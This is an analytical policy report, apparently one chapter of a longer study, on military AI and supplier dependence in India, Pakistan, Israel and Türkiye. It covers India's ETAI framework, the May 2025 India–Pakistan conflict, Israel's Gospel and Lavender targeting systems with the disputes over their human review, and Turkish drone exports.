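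Some Indian systems are already in service. In February 2023 the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, developed with the Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies. The drones can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns, artillery positions and bunkers. The swarm might count as an autonomous weapon, depending on whether a person picks each target, which is unclear from public descriptions.

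The army also says AI has given it warning of an attack. In February 2026 Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana said the army had used predictive tools in December 2022 to counter a Chinese attempt to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, on the disputed Himalayan border. Until then observers had assumed that the warning came from the United States. If Rana is right, home-built AI provided a warning that many people thought India needed a foreign partner to get. But this is one case, and the account comes from the army, which is claiming credit for it.

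### What ETAI asks of a system

In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework, or ETAI. It sets out five principles, with criteria for judging whether a system meets them. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) adds that separate guidelines give developers specific measures to take as they build a system. Chauhan stressed at the launch that AI systems must withstand attacks by an adversary, according to DRDO (2024).

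A model that marks military vehicles in drone footage can illustrate the principles. The questions below are examples and not ETAI's wording.

| Principle | What an evaluator might ask about the model |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Does it still find vehicles in dust, at dusk, or after the enemy has covered them with nets? |
| Safety and security | Could an enemy tamper with its training data, and what happens when it fails? |
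| Transparency | Can the operator see why it marked this truck, and can an investigator find out later? |
| Fairness | Does it mistake civilian lorries for military ones more often in some districts than in others? |
| Privacy | Who keeps the footage of people who were merely passing by? |

Human control over the use of force is not one of the five principles, though Indian officers do affirm it. Joshi quotes the deputy chief of the Integrated Defence Staff as saying that ultimate command responsibility stays with humans. But a framework for measuring trust can also lead to removing people from decisions. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025) proposes that armed forces begin with humans taking part throughout, then have humans supervise and step in when necessary, and finally move to full automation once they trust a system enough. Gowri works at an air power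 think tank, and the proposal is not government policy. It would be consistent with India's resistance to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though Pakistan supports such a treaty.

ETAI does not yet appear to be a certification requirement. CLAWS wrote in May 2026 that ETAI still had to be turned from a governance document into a working certification mechanism. Gowri finds that India's defence AI governance relies on internal practice, without formal legislation or penalties for noncompliance. Developers can therefore use ETAI as a checklist, but a system that does badly on it may still reach a military unit.

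CLAWS also rates ETAI as ahead of equivalent arrangements in the United States and China. The claim about the United States is hard to accept, because a directive it issued in 2012 required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. India could still offer ETAI to other countries as a shared set of tests, much as Ariga suggests for members of the chip supply chain. The offer would be more persuasive if India could point to a system that had failed the tests and been kept out of service.

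### India's foreign suppliers

India was the world's second-largest importer of major weapons in 2021–25, after Ukraine. Russia supplied 40 per cent of India's imports, France 29 per cent and Israel 15 per cent, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). Russia's share had been 70 per cent in 2011–15. India has moved towards Western suppliers over the decade, and no single government could now disarm it by refusing to sell.

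Pakistan's arms imports are more concentrated among a few suppliers than India's. On the SIPRI figures, India is as dependent as if it bought equal amounts from about three and a half suppliers, and Pakistan as if it bought equal amounts from about one and a half. This measure is one divided by the sum of the squares of each supplier's share of a country's imports.

SIPRI counts aircraft, ships and missiles, though, and India's dependence in computing is harder to spread among suppliers. Joshi puts India's stock of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, at around 38,000, with another 20,000 expected soon. China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. The armed forces have only part of these national totals. India has no factory that makes such processors, and Gowri says slow purchasing leaves the armed forces with hardware that is already out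 of date when it arrives.

Gowri also reports that India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services. Because the models are open, the main vulnerability is losing access to the cloud. The army seems to be addressing this with EKAM, which moves the data and models onto Indian premises and leaves chips as the main foreign component. Gowri wrote before June 2026, when the American cut-off of Fable 5 showed how suddenly access to a foreign-hosted model can end.

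In weapons, India's gaps are in the most advanced parts. Tarapore says India depends entirely on foreign jet engines, although it wants to build its own stealth fighter. An analyst whom Kathju interviewed said India still depends on state laboratories, foreign collaboration or both for engines, advanced sensors and missiles. India is therefore closest to sovereignty in the software that sorts sensor data, and much further from it in the chips that run the software and in many of the weapons that use the results.

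### Pakistan's programme and its Chinese equipment

The Pakistan Air Force opened its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in Islamabad in August 2020. Dawn reported that the air chief said at the ceremony that it would lead civil and military AI research and bring AI into air force operations. Profit's *PAF establishes center for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says the centre was also meant to develop sensor fusion, which combines what several radars and cameras detect into one picture, and to help Pakistan sign joint research agreements with other countries. CENTAIC later became part of the air force's technology park, NASTP. The army has its own Centre of Emerging Technologies.

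Little is known about what CENTAIC has produced, and its origins have become a political issue in India. In a speech on 29 July 2025 attacking the Indian government's handling of the war, Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in India's lower house, alleged that Pakistan had set up CENTAIC with Chinese help and that it connects the two countries' air forces through AI-based data exchange, according to Zee News' *Operation Sindoor Fallout*. His party's account of the speech, the Indian National Congress' *Government didn't have the political will to fight* (2025), covers his claims about Pakistani and Chinese military "fusion" but does not mention CENTAIC.

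The evidence for Chinese involvement in the centre is thin, and so far the allegation is one politician's claim. Another Indian source, the Takshashila Institution's *Limits of China-Pakistan Military Interoperability*, lists CENTAIC among Pakistan's own initiatives. It names the China-Pakistan Intelligent Systems Lab as the Chinese partnership instead. That lab opened in 2022 at a Pakistani university with an institute from Guangzhou, and it works on drone control and image recognition. The allegation about CENTAIC may still prove true, since the air force wanted foreign partners from the start.

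George and colleagues found that China supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's major arms imports in 2021–25, up from 73 per cent in 2016–20. Türkiye came second with 7 per cent. Pakistan's most advanced fighter, the J-10CE, is Chinese, and the two countries jointly developed Pakistan's most common modern fighter, the JF-17. Pakistan's PL-15 long-range air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defence system are also Chinese. Its armed forces reportedly use BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, for positioning and targeting.

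Pakistan makes some of this equipment itself. Upadhyaya (2026), in *Armed by China*, sorts Chinese deliveries since the 1960s into twelve categories and finds that eight include weapons made in Pakistan under Chinese licence. A licence helps with spare parts and repairs, but the design still belongs to the Chinese firm. According to the Takshashila Institution, China also withholds its stealth technology, its most advanced electronic warfare equipment and its best command networks.

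Pakistan flies Chinese CH-4 and Wing Loong II drones and Turkish models. It also makes its own, the Burraq and the Shahpar, although the Burraq closely resembles the Chinese CH-3. The Takshashila Institution notes that human pilots control most of the Chinese drones remotely. So Pakistan has a large drone fleet, but most of its drones are not autonomous weapons.

Data Link 17, which Pakistan developed with Chinese assistance, is probably its most important system for AI. It is a radio network through which aircraft, radars and command posts automatically exchange target positions. Pakistan also flies American F-16s and Swedish radar aircraft, whose Western data links and software don't work with Chinese ones, so it has had to make the two sets of equipment work together. A fusion model needs data from all of them, and Pakistan's engineers may understand that mixture better than any supplier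 does.

### The May 2025 conflict

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites in an operation it called Sindoor. Pakistani fighters shot down some Indian aircraft that night. Over the next few days, both sides launched waves of drones and missiles. On the night of 9–10 May, Pakistan attacked Indian air bases and India hit at least eleven Pakistani ones, and a ceasefire followed.

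The main account of India's AI in the fighting comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time. Sahni said the army had used 23 applications to merge data from many sensors and sources in real time. One collated electronic intelligence, such as radar and radio emissions, to identify and rank threats. Another, called Trinetra, worked with the surveillance project Sanjay to give commanders a common picture of the battlefield. Others forecast the weather.

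By this description, the applications were decision-support systems, and people still ordered the strikes. Sahni said they improved surveillance and made targeting more precise, but no independent measure exists of how much they helped. India's air defence depended heavily on a different network, the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System, which linked Russian S-400 missiles, Indian Akash missiles and shorter-range weapons.

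Pakistan's best evidence comes from the first night. Tarapore summarises a press investigation that attributed Pakistan's success to better command and control in the air, secure data links between its sensors and fighters, and PL-15 missiles whose effective range was much longer than Indian forces had estimated. A fighter that searches with its own radar gives away its presence. If a distant radar finds the target and sends its position over the data link, the fighter can approach with its radar off and fire before the other pilot knows it is there. An Indian Air Force assessment reportedly reached similar conclusions about Pakistan's better-connected force.

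None of this needs AI, and no public evidence connects CENTAIC's software to the shootdowns, though Zee News says the centre was central to Pakistan's performance. India also made Pakistan's task easier by attacking the nine sites without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences, a step normal doctrine would require. Gandhi says the government forbade the pilots to hit those defences. India changed its tactics after the losses, and its later strikes on air bases succeeded.

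The two governments still dispute much of what happened:

- **Indian losses.** The Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), an Indian government statement of 14 May, said the strikes had cost no Indian assets. Chauhan later admitted that India had lost aircraft on the first night but would not say how many or which types. Gandhi told parliament the number was five. Choi and Panda (2026), in *Forging the Arsenal Corridor*, say that a J-10CE reportedly shot down at least one French-made Rafale.

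- **Chinese air defences.** The Indian statement says that the air force bypassed and jammed them and completed its mission in 23 minutes. India's strikes did get through, but Pakistan's version of the war is about its fighters. The presidency's account of *President Zardari Makes Historic First Visit by a Foreign Leader*, to a Chinese aircraft factory, presents the J-10 and JF-17 as having proved themselves.

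- **Chinese help during the fighting.** Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy army chief, said China had given Pakistan live monitoring and advice and had treated the war as a "live lab" for its weapons. Takshashila Institution repeats reports that China passed on satellite images of Indian troop movements and air bases, but finds no evidence of a routine arrangement for sharing intelligence in real time. Both could be true if China helped for a few days without a permanent system.

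- **The Chinese share of Pakistan's arsenal.** Upadhyaya cites reports that more than 80 per cent of the hardware Pakistan used in the conflict was Chinese. That is almost exactly China's share of Pakistan's recent imports, which is a different quantity, so someone has probably confused the two.

The war is weak evidence about the quality of China's own forces, because Pakistan's PL-15 and HQ-9 are shorter-range versions of the weapons China's military keeps for itself. It is better evidence about the value of networks. On the night of India's most damaging failure, Pakistan's sensors and shooters were well connected, and Indian intelligence was wrong about the range of one missile.

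### Shorter decisions between nuclear rivals

Indian writing on military AI treats speed as a benefit. Gowri expects AI to shorten the "decision time cycle" of senior commanders, and CLAWS describes warfare shifting towards lethal action at machine speed. Indian and Pakistani commanders have never had much time to respond to each other's attacks. A BrahMos cruise missile, which India first fired in combat in May 2025, flies at almost three times the speed of sound and covers 300 kilometres in five or six minutes.

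The time a leader has to decide how to respond to a missile is its flight time minus the time the armed forces need to identify it and carry out an order. If the flight takes six minutes, identification three and carrying out the order two, the leader has one minute. AI that cuts identification to thirty seconds raises this to three and a half minutes. The best argument for faster software is that, by this arithmetic, it makes a mistaken response less likely.

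The argument depends on leaders using the saved time to think. They may instead act sooner, because the software also helps each side find the other's radars and launchers faster. A general who believes the enemy can locate and destroy an air defence battery within minutes has a reason to use the battery at once or to attack first. This reason becomes stronger as both sides trust their targeting systems more.

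Alerts also become less reliable in a crisis, when leaders most want to rely on them. Suppose a tool detects real preparations for an attack 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given alert is real is 0.95p / (0.95p + f(1 − p)), where p is the probability of real preparations on that day and f is the probability that the tool raises a false alarm on a day without any. The figures below are illustrative.

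| Situation | p | f | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Crisis, same false-alarm rate | 1 in 5 | 1% | 96% |
| Crisis, and the rival is moving forces to defend itself | 1 in 5 | 20% | 54% |

The third row is the realistic one. In a crisis both militaries move aircraft, switch on radars and send out drones, and much of this looks the same whether they mean to attack or defend. A commander who knows the tool is usually right in tests may treat an alert as near certain when such alerts are right only slightly more than half the time. The tool also has little training data, because India and Pakistan have had few crises and the 2025 one was unlike those before it.

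Tarapore gives political reasons to expect the next conflict to escalate faster, none of which depends on AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has nearly committed India to a military response after another terrorist attack, and has said India will no longer distinguish between terrorist groups and the Pakistan Army. The next war would therefore begin with two armies fighting each other, and both would want to strike decisively early. Pakistan played down Indian raids in 2016 and 2019, but it can't play down strikes that India broadcasts on video. It may also have learned that escalation brings in American diplomats to stop the fighting on favorable terms.

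India's losses in 2025 add to the danger, because its pilots will presumably want to destroy Pakistan's radars and data links at the start of the next conflict. Pakistan's leaders would rely on those systems to see an attack coming. If they lost them in the first hour, they might wonder whether their nuclear forces were next. In 2025 India hit Nur Khan, the air base that serves Pakistan's high command, and it may also have hit Kirana Hills, a reported nuclear storage site. The two states, both outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exchange lists of nuclear sites every year but have no similar arrangement for incidents involving AI or drones.

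The 2025 conflict is a reason for caution about all this. Both governments had advanced sensors and fast missiles, yet they accepted a ceasefire after four days. Modi's government also showed restraint after a bomb went off in New Delhi in November 2025, and the authorities quickly concluded that the attackers were Indians with no apparent backing from Pakistan. People still had time to find out who was responsible, and faster software would be most dangerous if it led governments to give up that time.

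### What each side learned about suppliers

India's government presented the war as a triumph for home-made weapons. Tarapore disagrees, because many of the most important systems were foreign, including the Rafales and the French missiles and bombs they carried. "Home-made" can also include weapons made with foreign partners. In its statement, the government praised Indian drone companies and named a Bengaluru firm that makes the SkyStriker attack drone with Israel's Elbit Systems.

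India has since tried to buy more from abroad while gaining more control over what it buys. In August 2025 the air force decided to seek 114 more Rafales, to be built in India, and Tarapore expects the purchase to run well into the 2030s. The air force is poorly placed to wait for Indian designs. It has 29 squadrons against an authorised 42, and its chief said after the war that "not a single project that I can think of has been completed on time."

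Under draft purchasing rules that India's defence ministry released in February 2026, the country would jointly develop weapons and hold the intellectual property, instead of making foreign designs under technology-transfer deals, according to the defence publisher Janes. *The Many Firsts In India's New Defence Acquisition Policy* (Pant and Ankit K, 2026) describes the same change of priorities. For AI, owning the intellectual property could matter more than the place of manufacture, because India could then retrain and test a drone's software without asking the supplier.

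None of the main foreign systems India used in the conflict came from the United States, and India's relations with Washington deteriorated sharply soon afterwards. Tarapore reports that India's political class is now united in doubting American reliability. This distrust is growing even though India has the fewest alternatives to American processors and cloud services, which are much harder for it to replace than Russian missiles.

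Pakistan learned earlier that a foreign supplier can cut off arms. The United States embargoed arms to both countries during their wars of 1965 and 1971, which hurt Pakistan much more because it relied almost entirely on American equipment. American law sharply reduced arms sales to Pakistan again from 1990, and the first Trump administration suspended most military aid in 2018. China stepped in as a supplier each time. The 2025 war seems to have confirmed to Pakistan's leaders that buying from China was the right choice. Choi and Panda describe a reported deal for China's J-35A stealth fighter, and the Pakistan Navy commissioned the first of eight Chinese-designed submarines in April 2026.

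Small Wars Journal's *Arms Without Strings* (2026) explains that Chinese weapons cost less and come with few political conditions, but that after-sales support is weak and Beijing could switch off BeiDou satellite navigation in a region where it didn't want a partner to fight. Takshashila Institution asks whether China could keep supplying Pakistan while fighting a war over Taiwan. Pakistan has a second source of drones in Turkey, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, which controls upgrades to its F-16s.

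China could try to restrain Pakistan in a crisis by delaying missiles or software updates, but it has few reasons to do so. Pakistan receives 61 per cent of China's arms exports and keeps much of the Indian army on India's western border, away from China. Delays would also take effect slowly, because Pakistan already has the weapons and makes some of them itself. China could more usefully build limits on autonomy into the systems it exports, which would reach Pakistan's forces without Pakistan signing anything. India has no supplier with that much influence, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could shape part of Pakistan's arsenal and leave India's almost untouched. Pakistan would then have a strong reason to look for weapons elsewhere.

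## Israel: advanced military AI on American infrastructure

Israel has used AI in war on a larger scale than almost any other middle power. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have relied on it in Gaza since 2023, and more recently in Lebanon and Iran. Israeli soldiers wrote much of the software, but the chips and some of the data centres and models are American. Israel is therefore a good test of whether a state can lead in using military AI while others control the technology it depends on.

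### Gospel and Lavender

The IDF's two best-known AI tools are decision-support systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other fixed objects as possible targets, and Lavender deals with people. The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in Gaza in 2021. Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes, was first used in combat in the same operation, according to IEMed (2025), a yearbook from a Barcelona institute.

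A public statement by the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) explains how Gospel works. The system combines data from separate databases, which can hold satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents. It then points an analyst to objects that seem more likely than others to be linked to an armed group. The analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target before a commander decides whether to strike.

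In a November 2023 press release quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, the IDF said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. The match rate alone can't show whether analysts checked the evidence and agreed or simply accepted the machine's suggestion.

Lavender dates from 2020. Fortune (2024) reports that the army trained it on data about known militants, and that it scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the Jerusalem Post, which draws on a Washington Post investigation, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phone numbers and addresses, or appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score. People who flee bombing also change addresses often, so the model may have been least reliable during the bombing,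 when the army used it most.

The army turns the scores into a target list by choosing a cut-off. A lower cut-off includes more fighters but also more people who aren't fighters, so the number of mistakes depends partly on how many targets commanders want. One intelligence officer told reporters that superiors were always pressing for more targets. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could bomb them after they had gone home.

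### What the officers checked

The IDF and its critics disagree most about what happens between a target being listed and being bombed. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Their account of the war's first weeks differs from the IDF's on almost every point.

| | The six officers | The IDF |
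|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence and is not a list of approved targets |
| What the human checker does | Spends about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belongs to a man | Examines each target independently and may not rely on the tool alone |
| Who decides | A person who often acts as a "rubber stamp" | A commander, who must assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike |
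| Errors | About 10 per cent of those marked | The tools make errors less likely |

The 10 per cent figure comes from the army's own test. Ynet reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and judged 90 per cent correct, after which the IDF approved extensive use.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Because that is only about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.2 million inhabitants, the model would have classified nearly every civilian correctly and still marked thousands of them. Confirming that the target was male would have caught women whom Lavender had wrongly marked, but not men.

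The size of the list also limits how carefully anyone can check it. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, but at half an hour each the work would take nine officers a year. An army that wants thousands of targets in the first weeks of a war has to find many more analysts or accept brief checks.

The officers are anonymous and describe only part of the war, but the Washington Post separately found three people who described a scoring program. Their account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial to the Guardian that it uses any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The two sides' accounts of the time spent checking may both be accurate, since the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what people did under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis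 on a law site, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Outside assessments are mostly critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, including Gospel and Lavender, and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI, a London defence institute, concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the IDF used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. It also concludes that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. The IDF told the Washington Post (in a report carried by the NZ Herald) that the tools had reduced harm to civilians.

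Casualty figures are weak evidence about Lavender in particular because they cover deaths from every kind of attack. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that a classified army database named 47,653 members of armed groups, and that the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them by May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 dead, so the outlets concluded that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, called this a distortion. The calculation treats any dead fighters the army had not named as civilians, so 83 per cent is probably too high.

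In both accounts, a person approves each strike, so only a norm on how long the check takes or what evidence the checker must see would distinguish between them. Outsiders would have great trouble verifying compliance with such a norm, because the facts remain in doubt even after testimony from six insiders and a detailed official reply.

### Who builds the systems

The idea behind these tools came partly from Unit 8200, the IDF's signals-intelligence unit. A 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", who was or later became the unit's commander, described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and argued for a machine that could produce thousands of targets during a war.

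Unit 8200 runs an innovation centre, the Studio, where serving soldiers work with reservists who have jobs at Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to All Israel News. The IDF also uses systems modelled on GPT to sort Arabic-language social media. Few other middle powers can call up engineers from the leading American AI companies for military service, which is one reason Israel can write software that others have to buy.

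Another unit, Matzpen, builds the command systems. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, written during the war with Iran in March 2026, describes Loham, which matches targets with the available aircraft, munitions and fuel, and Genie, a chatbot that the army's new AI division developed for classified material. Genie started as an office aid and now advises commanders on managing combat. Ynet reports strikes on more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or about 1,000 a day, though this may include American strikes. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that the IDF hit 22,000 targets in Gaza over the first ten weeks, or about 320 a day.

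Around the start of 2025 the defence ministry opened an AI and Autonomy Administration, its first new administration in more than two decades. The ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025) says the administration brings together army units, universities, arms firms and start-ups. The business newspaper Calcalist reports that the ministry had by then signed contracts with 86 start-ups since the Gaza war began, five times as many as in the year before. Large firms have benefited too, and Rozouvan's *Israel's Ministry of Defense creates AI and Autonomy Administration* mentions contracts of about 40 million dollars with Elbit Systems in December 2024.

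The IDF is creating a branch for unmanned systems and AI on land, at sea and in the air. Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reported in September 2026 that it would open by early December. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said unmanned systems would work alongside soldiers or carry out missions independently. If those independent missions include choosing targets, Israel will be moving from decision support to autonomous weapons.

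### Israeli plans, American chips

Israel has much less computing power than its military record might suggest. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that grew out of the Russian search firm Yandex, was selected to build its national supercomputer. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* puts the cost at more than 500 million shekels (roughly 150 million dollars), of which the state pays 160 million shekels. Globes' *Nebius to build Israel's national supercomputer* (2025) reported that Nebius offered 4,000 Nvidia B200 processors in its bid. In January 2026 the authority invited companies and researchers to apply for discounted use of 1,000 of them. The machine is therefore mainly a civilian resource, and the army benefits from it only indirectly.

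Government plans are much bigger. A team under Jacob Nagel, a former national security adviser, proposed spending 18 billion shekels on a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. In August 2026 the new National AI Directorate replaced that proposal with a stated intention to buy up to 100,000 chips within a few years. The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* notes that the directorate gave no cost or itemised budget.

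Even 100,000 chips would be only a thirtieth of the number Leicht thought a coalition of democracies would need to reach the frontier. They would also be American chips, subject to export licences over which Israel has no say. Nvidia has large design offices in Israel, but the country has no factory that could make such processors. Israel's plan for sovereign AI would give it control of more data centres, and it would buy more from Nvidia.

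The directorate's head, Erez Askal, said in November 2026 that countries could lose large parts of their sovereignty to foreign firms within five to seven years unless they plan how to control AI in their infrastructure. He was thinking mainly of electricity, water and health care, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. *Israel built the Iron Dome*, an opinion article in the same newspaper that month, applies the argument to defence. It urges the government to fund a frontier model in the 2027 budget, arguing that Israel will otherwise need permission to defend itself against the next attack on its networks.

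The army has also made smaller purchases under the same label. In August 2026 the defence ministry ordered a "sovereign AI platform" from an Israeli company for 14.9 million shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. That could pay for software that runs other developers' models on Israeli premises, but it is far too little to train a frontier model.

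### American clouds, models and aid

The Israeli government signed its main cloud contract, the 1.2 billion dollar Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon in 2021. It covers AI services as well as storage, and IsraelValley's *Project Nimbus* (2026) notes that the parties kept the details secret. In October 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported, from leaked documents, that the contract forbids the companies from cutting off service even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. Such a clause protects Israel if employees, shareholders or public relations staff press a company to end service, but it would give little protection against an order from the American government, which the companies would have to obey.

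The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a November 2026 Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. According to the investigation, an IDF department sent the photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024 for face recognition with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. The IDF said it does not comment on contracts related to operational needs. Amazon's cloud division said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud.

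Amazon's answer weakens the idea that suppliers could restrain military AI. A cloud company can enforce conditions only if it knows when a customer breaks them, and these companies offer privacy to all customers, including armies. Journalists learned of the photographs more than two years after the army uploaded them.

The IDF has also used American models. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the IDF's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the October 2023 attack. It used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which analysts could check against the in-house targeting systems. A mistranslated message could affect a target list without anyone in the targeting unit noticing. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but in September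 it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

Israel depends on the United States most for weapons. Under a 2016 agreement, the United States gives Israel 38 billion dollars in military aid over the ten years to 2028. Most of it buys American equipment, and the share Israel may spend at its own firms falls to zero by 2028.

The two armies are also connecting their networks. Matzpen wrote software that lets Israeli and American systems exchange target locations, and an American radar in the Gulf can alert an Israeli battery to an Iranian missile before the battery detects it. Ynet reports that the two countries have built a "secure data space" where their models train on shared operational data. Israel gets earlier warning and better training data, and American commanders get a close view of how Israel fights. In January 2026 Israel joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain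 initiative. If Ariga's idea of testing standards for Pax Silica members were adopted, Israel would have the most combat systems to test of any member.

### Exports

Israel is a major supplier as well as a customer. Its defence ministry counted about $14.8 billion in export agreements for 2024, a record at the time. In November 2026, the ministry hosted a delegation from Peru and sent its director general to Morocco.

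Shephard Media's *Israel sets up new department to boost development of AI and autonomy* uses the Harpy as its example of Israeli autonomy. The Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects radar signals and dives on a radar of the type it was programmed to find. No operator picks the particular radar, which makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon by most definitions. Its successor, the Harop, also has a camera, so an operator can choose the target or call off the attack.

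India has bought both. Pakistan's army reported shooting down Harops during the May 2025 fighting, when India was trying to destroy Pakistani radars. Cheap weapons that hunt radars make such attacks easier. Israel, which like India and Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no part in any arrangement between the two countries, but its products affect how quickly a crisis between them could escalate.

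Other exports are more modest. Grey Dynamics' *Israeli Military AI* describes the SMASH rifle sight, which uses image processing to identify targets and which Israeli soldiers have used in Gaza and the West Bank. India's navy ordered a version in 2020.

Countries that buy Israeli systems also learn how Israel uses them, both from Israeli instructors and from default settings that reflect Israeli use. Firms advertise that the IDF has proved their products in combat, which encourages buyers to treat Israeli standards of human review as normal. Israel does not appear to have sold Gospel or Lavender, and a buyer would struggle to copy them without years of intensive surveillance of a small territory. But other armies can copy the method of scoring everyone, setting a cut-off and having people check the results quickly.

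The United States has sometimes stopped Israeli exports. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of a radar aircraft to China under American pressure. In 2005 Washington objected to Israeli work on Harpys that China had already bought, and suspended some joint projects until Israel accepted tighter controls. Israel passed a new export control law in 2007. So a supplier can slow the spread of autonomous weapons through a client that needs its help. But Washington used that power to keep technology from a rival, and has shown little interest in using it to limit sales to India.

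### Independence layer by layer

| Layer | Israel's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training data | Its own, from surveillance and combat, though some copies sit in Amazon's data centres |
| Targeting and command software | Its own, with links to American systems |
| General-purpose models | An in-house chatbot for classified work, and American commercial models for at least some transcription and translation |
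| Data centres | Its own classified networks, plus American clouds on Israeli soil |
| Chips | American designs from foreign factories, with no domestic substitute |
| Weapons | Its own drones, missiles and air defences, but American combat aircraft and many American bombs |

Israel is most independent in the layers of its military AI that determine how it chooses targets. If the United States cut off processor sales, Lavender and Loham would probably keep running for years on the chips Israel already has. Export controls on chips could keep Israel from reaching the AI frontier, but they could do little to make officers spend more than 20 seconds reviewing each person identified as a target.

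An American government that wanted to change how Israel uses AI would get quicker and greater results by attaching conditions to bombs than to chips. Software that finds 1,000 targets a day is of little use without enough munitions to hit them, so faster targeting makes Israel more dependent on American resupply.

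## Türkiye, South Korea, Ukraine, Europe and the Gulf

Few countries could copy Israel's route to military AI, which depends on a close American alliance and on reservists from the largest American technology companies. Among other middle powers, Türkiye has built on its drone industry, South Korea on its chipmakers and arms factories, and Ukraine on the enormous amounts of footage from its war. All of them rely on foreign suppliers, some of which could stop a system within a day, while others would need years.

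### Türkiye: drones for almost any buyer

American embargoes did much to create Türkiye's arms industry. Congress cut off arms sales after Türkiye invaded Cyprus in 1974, and imposed a "shadow embargo" in 2019 after a Turkish incursion into northern Syria. Stein's *Low-tech cash cows and high-tech bottlenecks* (2026) describes how Ankara responded by investing in its own technology and removing American parts from its supply chain.

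Türkiye's best-known military products are the armed drones of Baykar, an Istanbul company. Baykar (2026) reports exports of $2.2 billion in 2025, or 88 per cent of its revenue, and contracts with 37 countries. Stein says Baykar sells to basically any customer, and that its TB2 drone won buyers not served by the American Reaper, which costs more and has tighter export limits. According to George and colleagues, Türkiye's share of world exports of major arms doubled from 0.9 per cent in 2016–20 to 1.8 per cent in 2021–25. Al-Monitor (2026) describes these sales as a diplomatic tool, because training, maintenance and joint production tie the buyer to Türkiye for years.

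Pakistan is the largest customer, with 16 per cent of Türkiye's exports. Mandal (2026), in *Special Report*, noted that footage released by Pakistan's air force in September 2026 showed the TB2 and the larger Akıncı. The Sivrisinek ("mosquito"), a cheap attack drone that Baykar unveiled in May 2026, is a joint development project of the two countries, according to Sauer (2026), in *SAHA 2026*. If China ever delayed software updates to restrain Pakistan, Türkiye could fill part of the gap, though it could not replace China's fighters and long-range missiles.

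These newer drones are more autonomous than the TB2, which a pilot flies remotely. In a demonstration on 17 April 2026, five of Baykar's K2 attack drones flew above a swarm of ten Sivrisineks. Baykar (2026) says the test showed AI-supported swarming, navigation without satellites and automatic target detection. This is the company's account of a staged event, and it does not make clear whether a person approved each target. If nobody did, the Sivrisinek would be an autonomous weapon.

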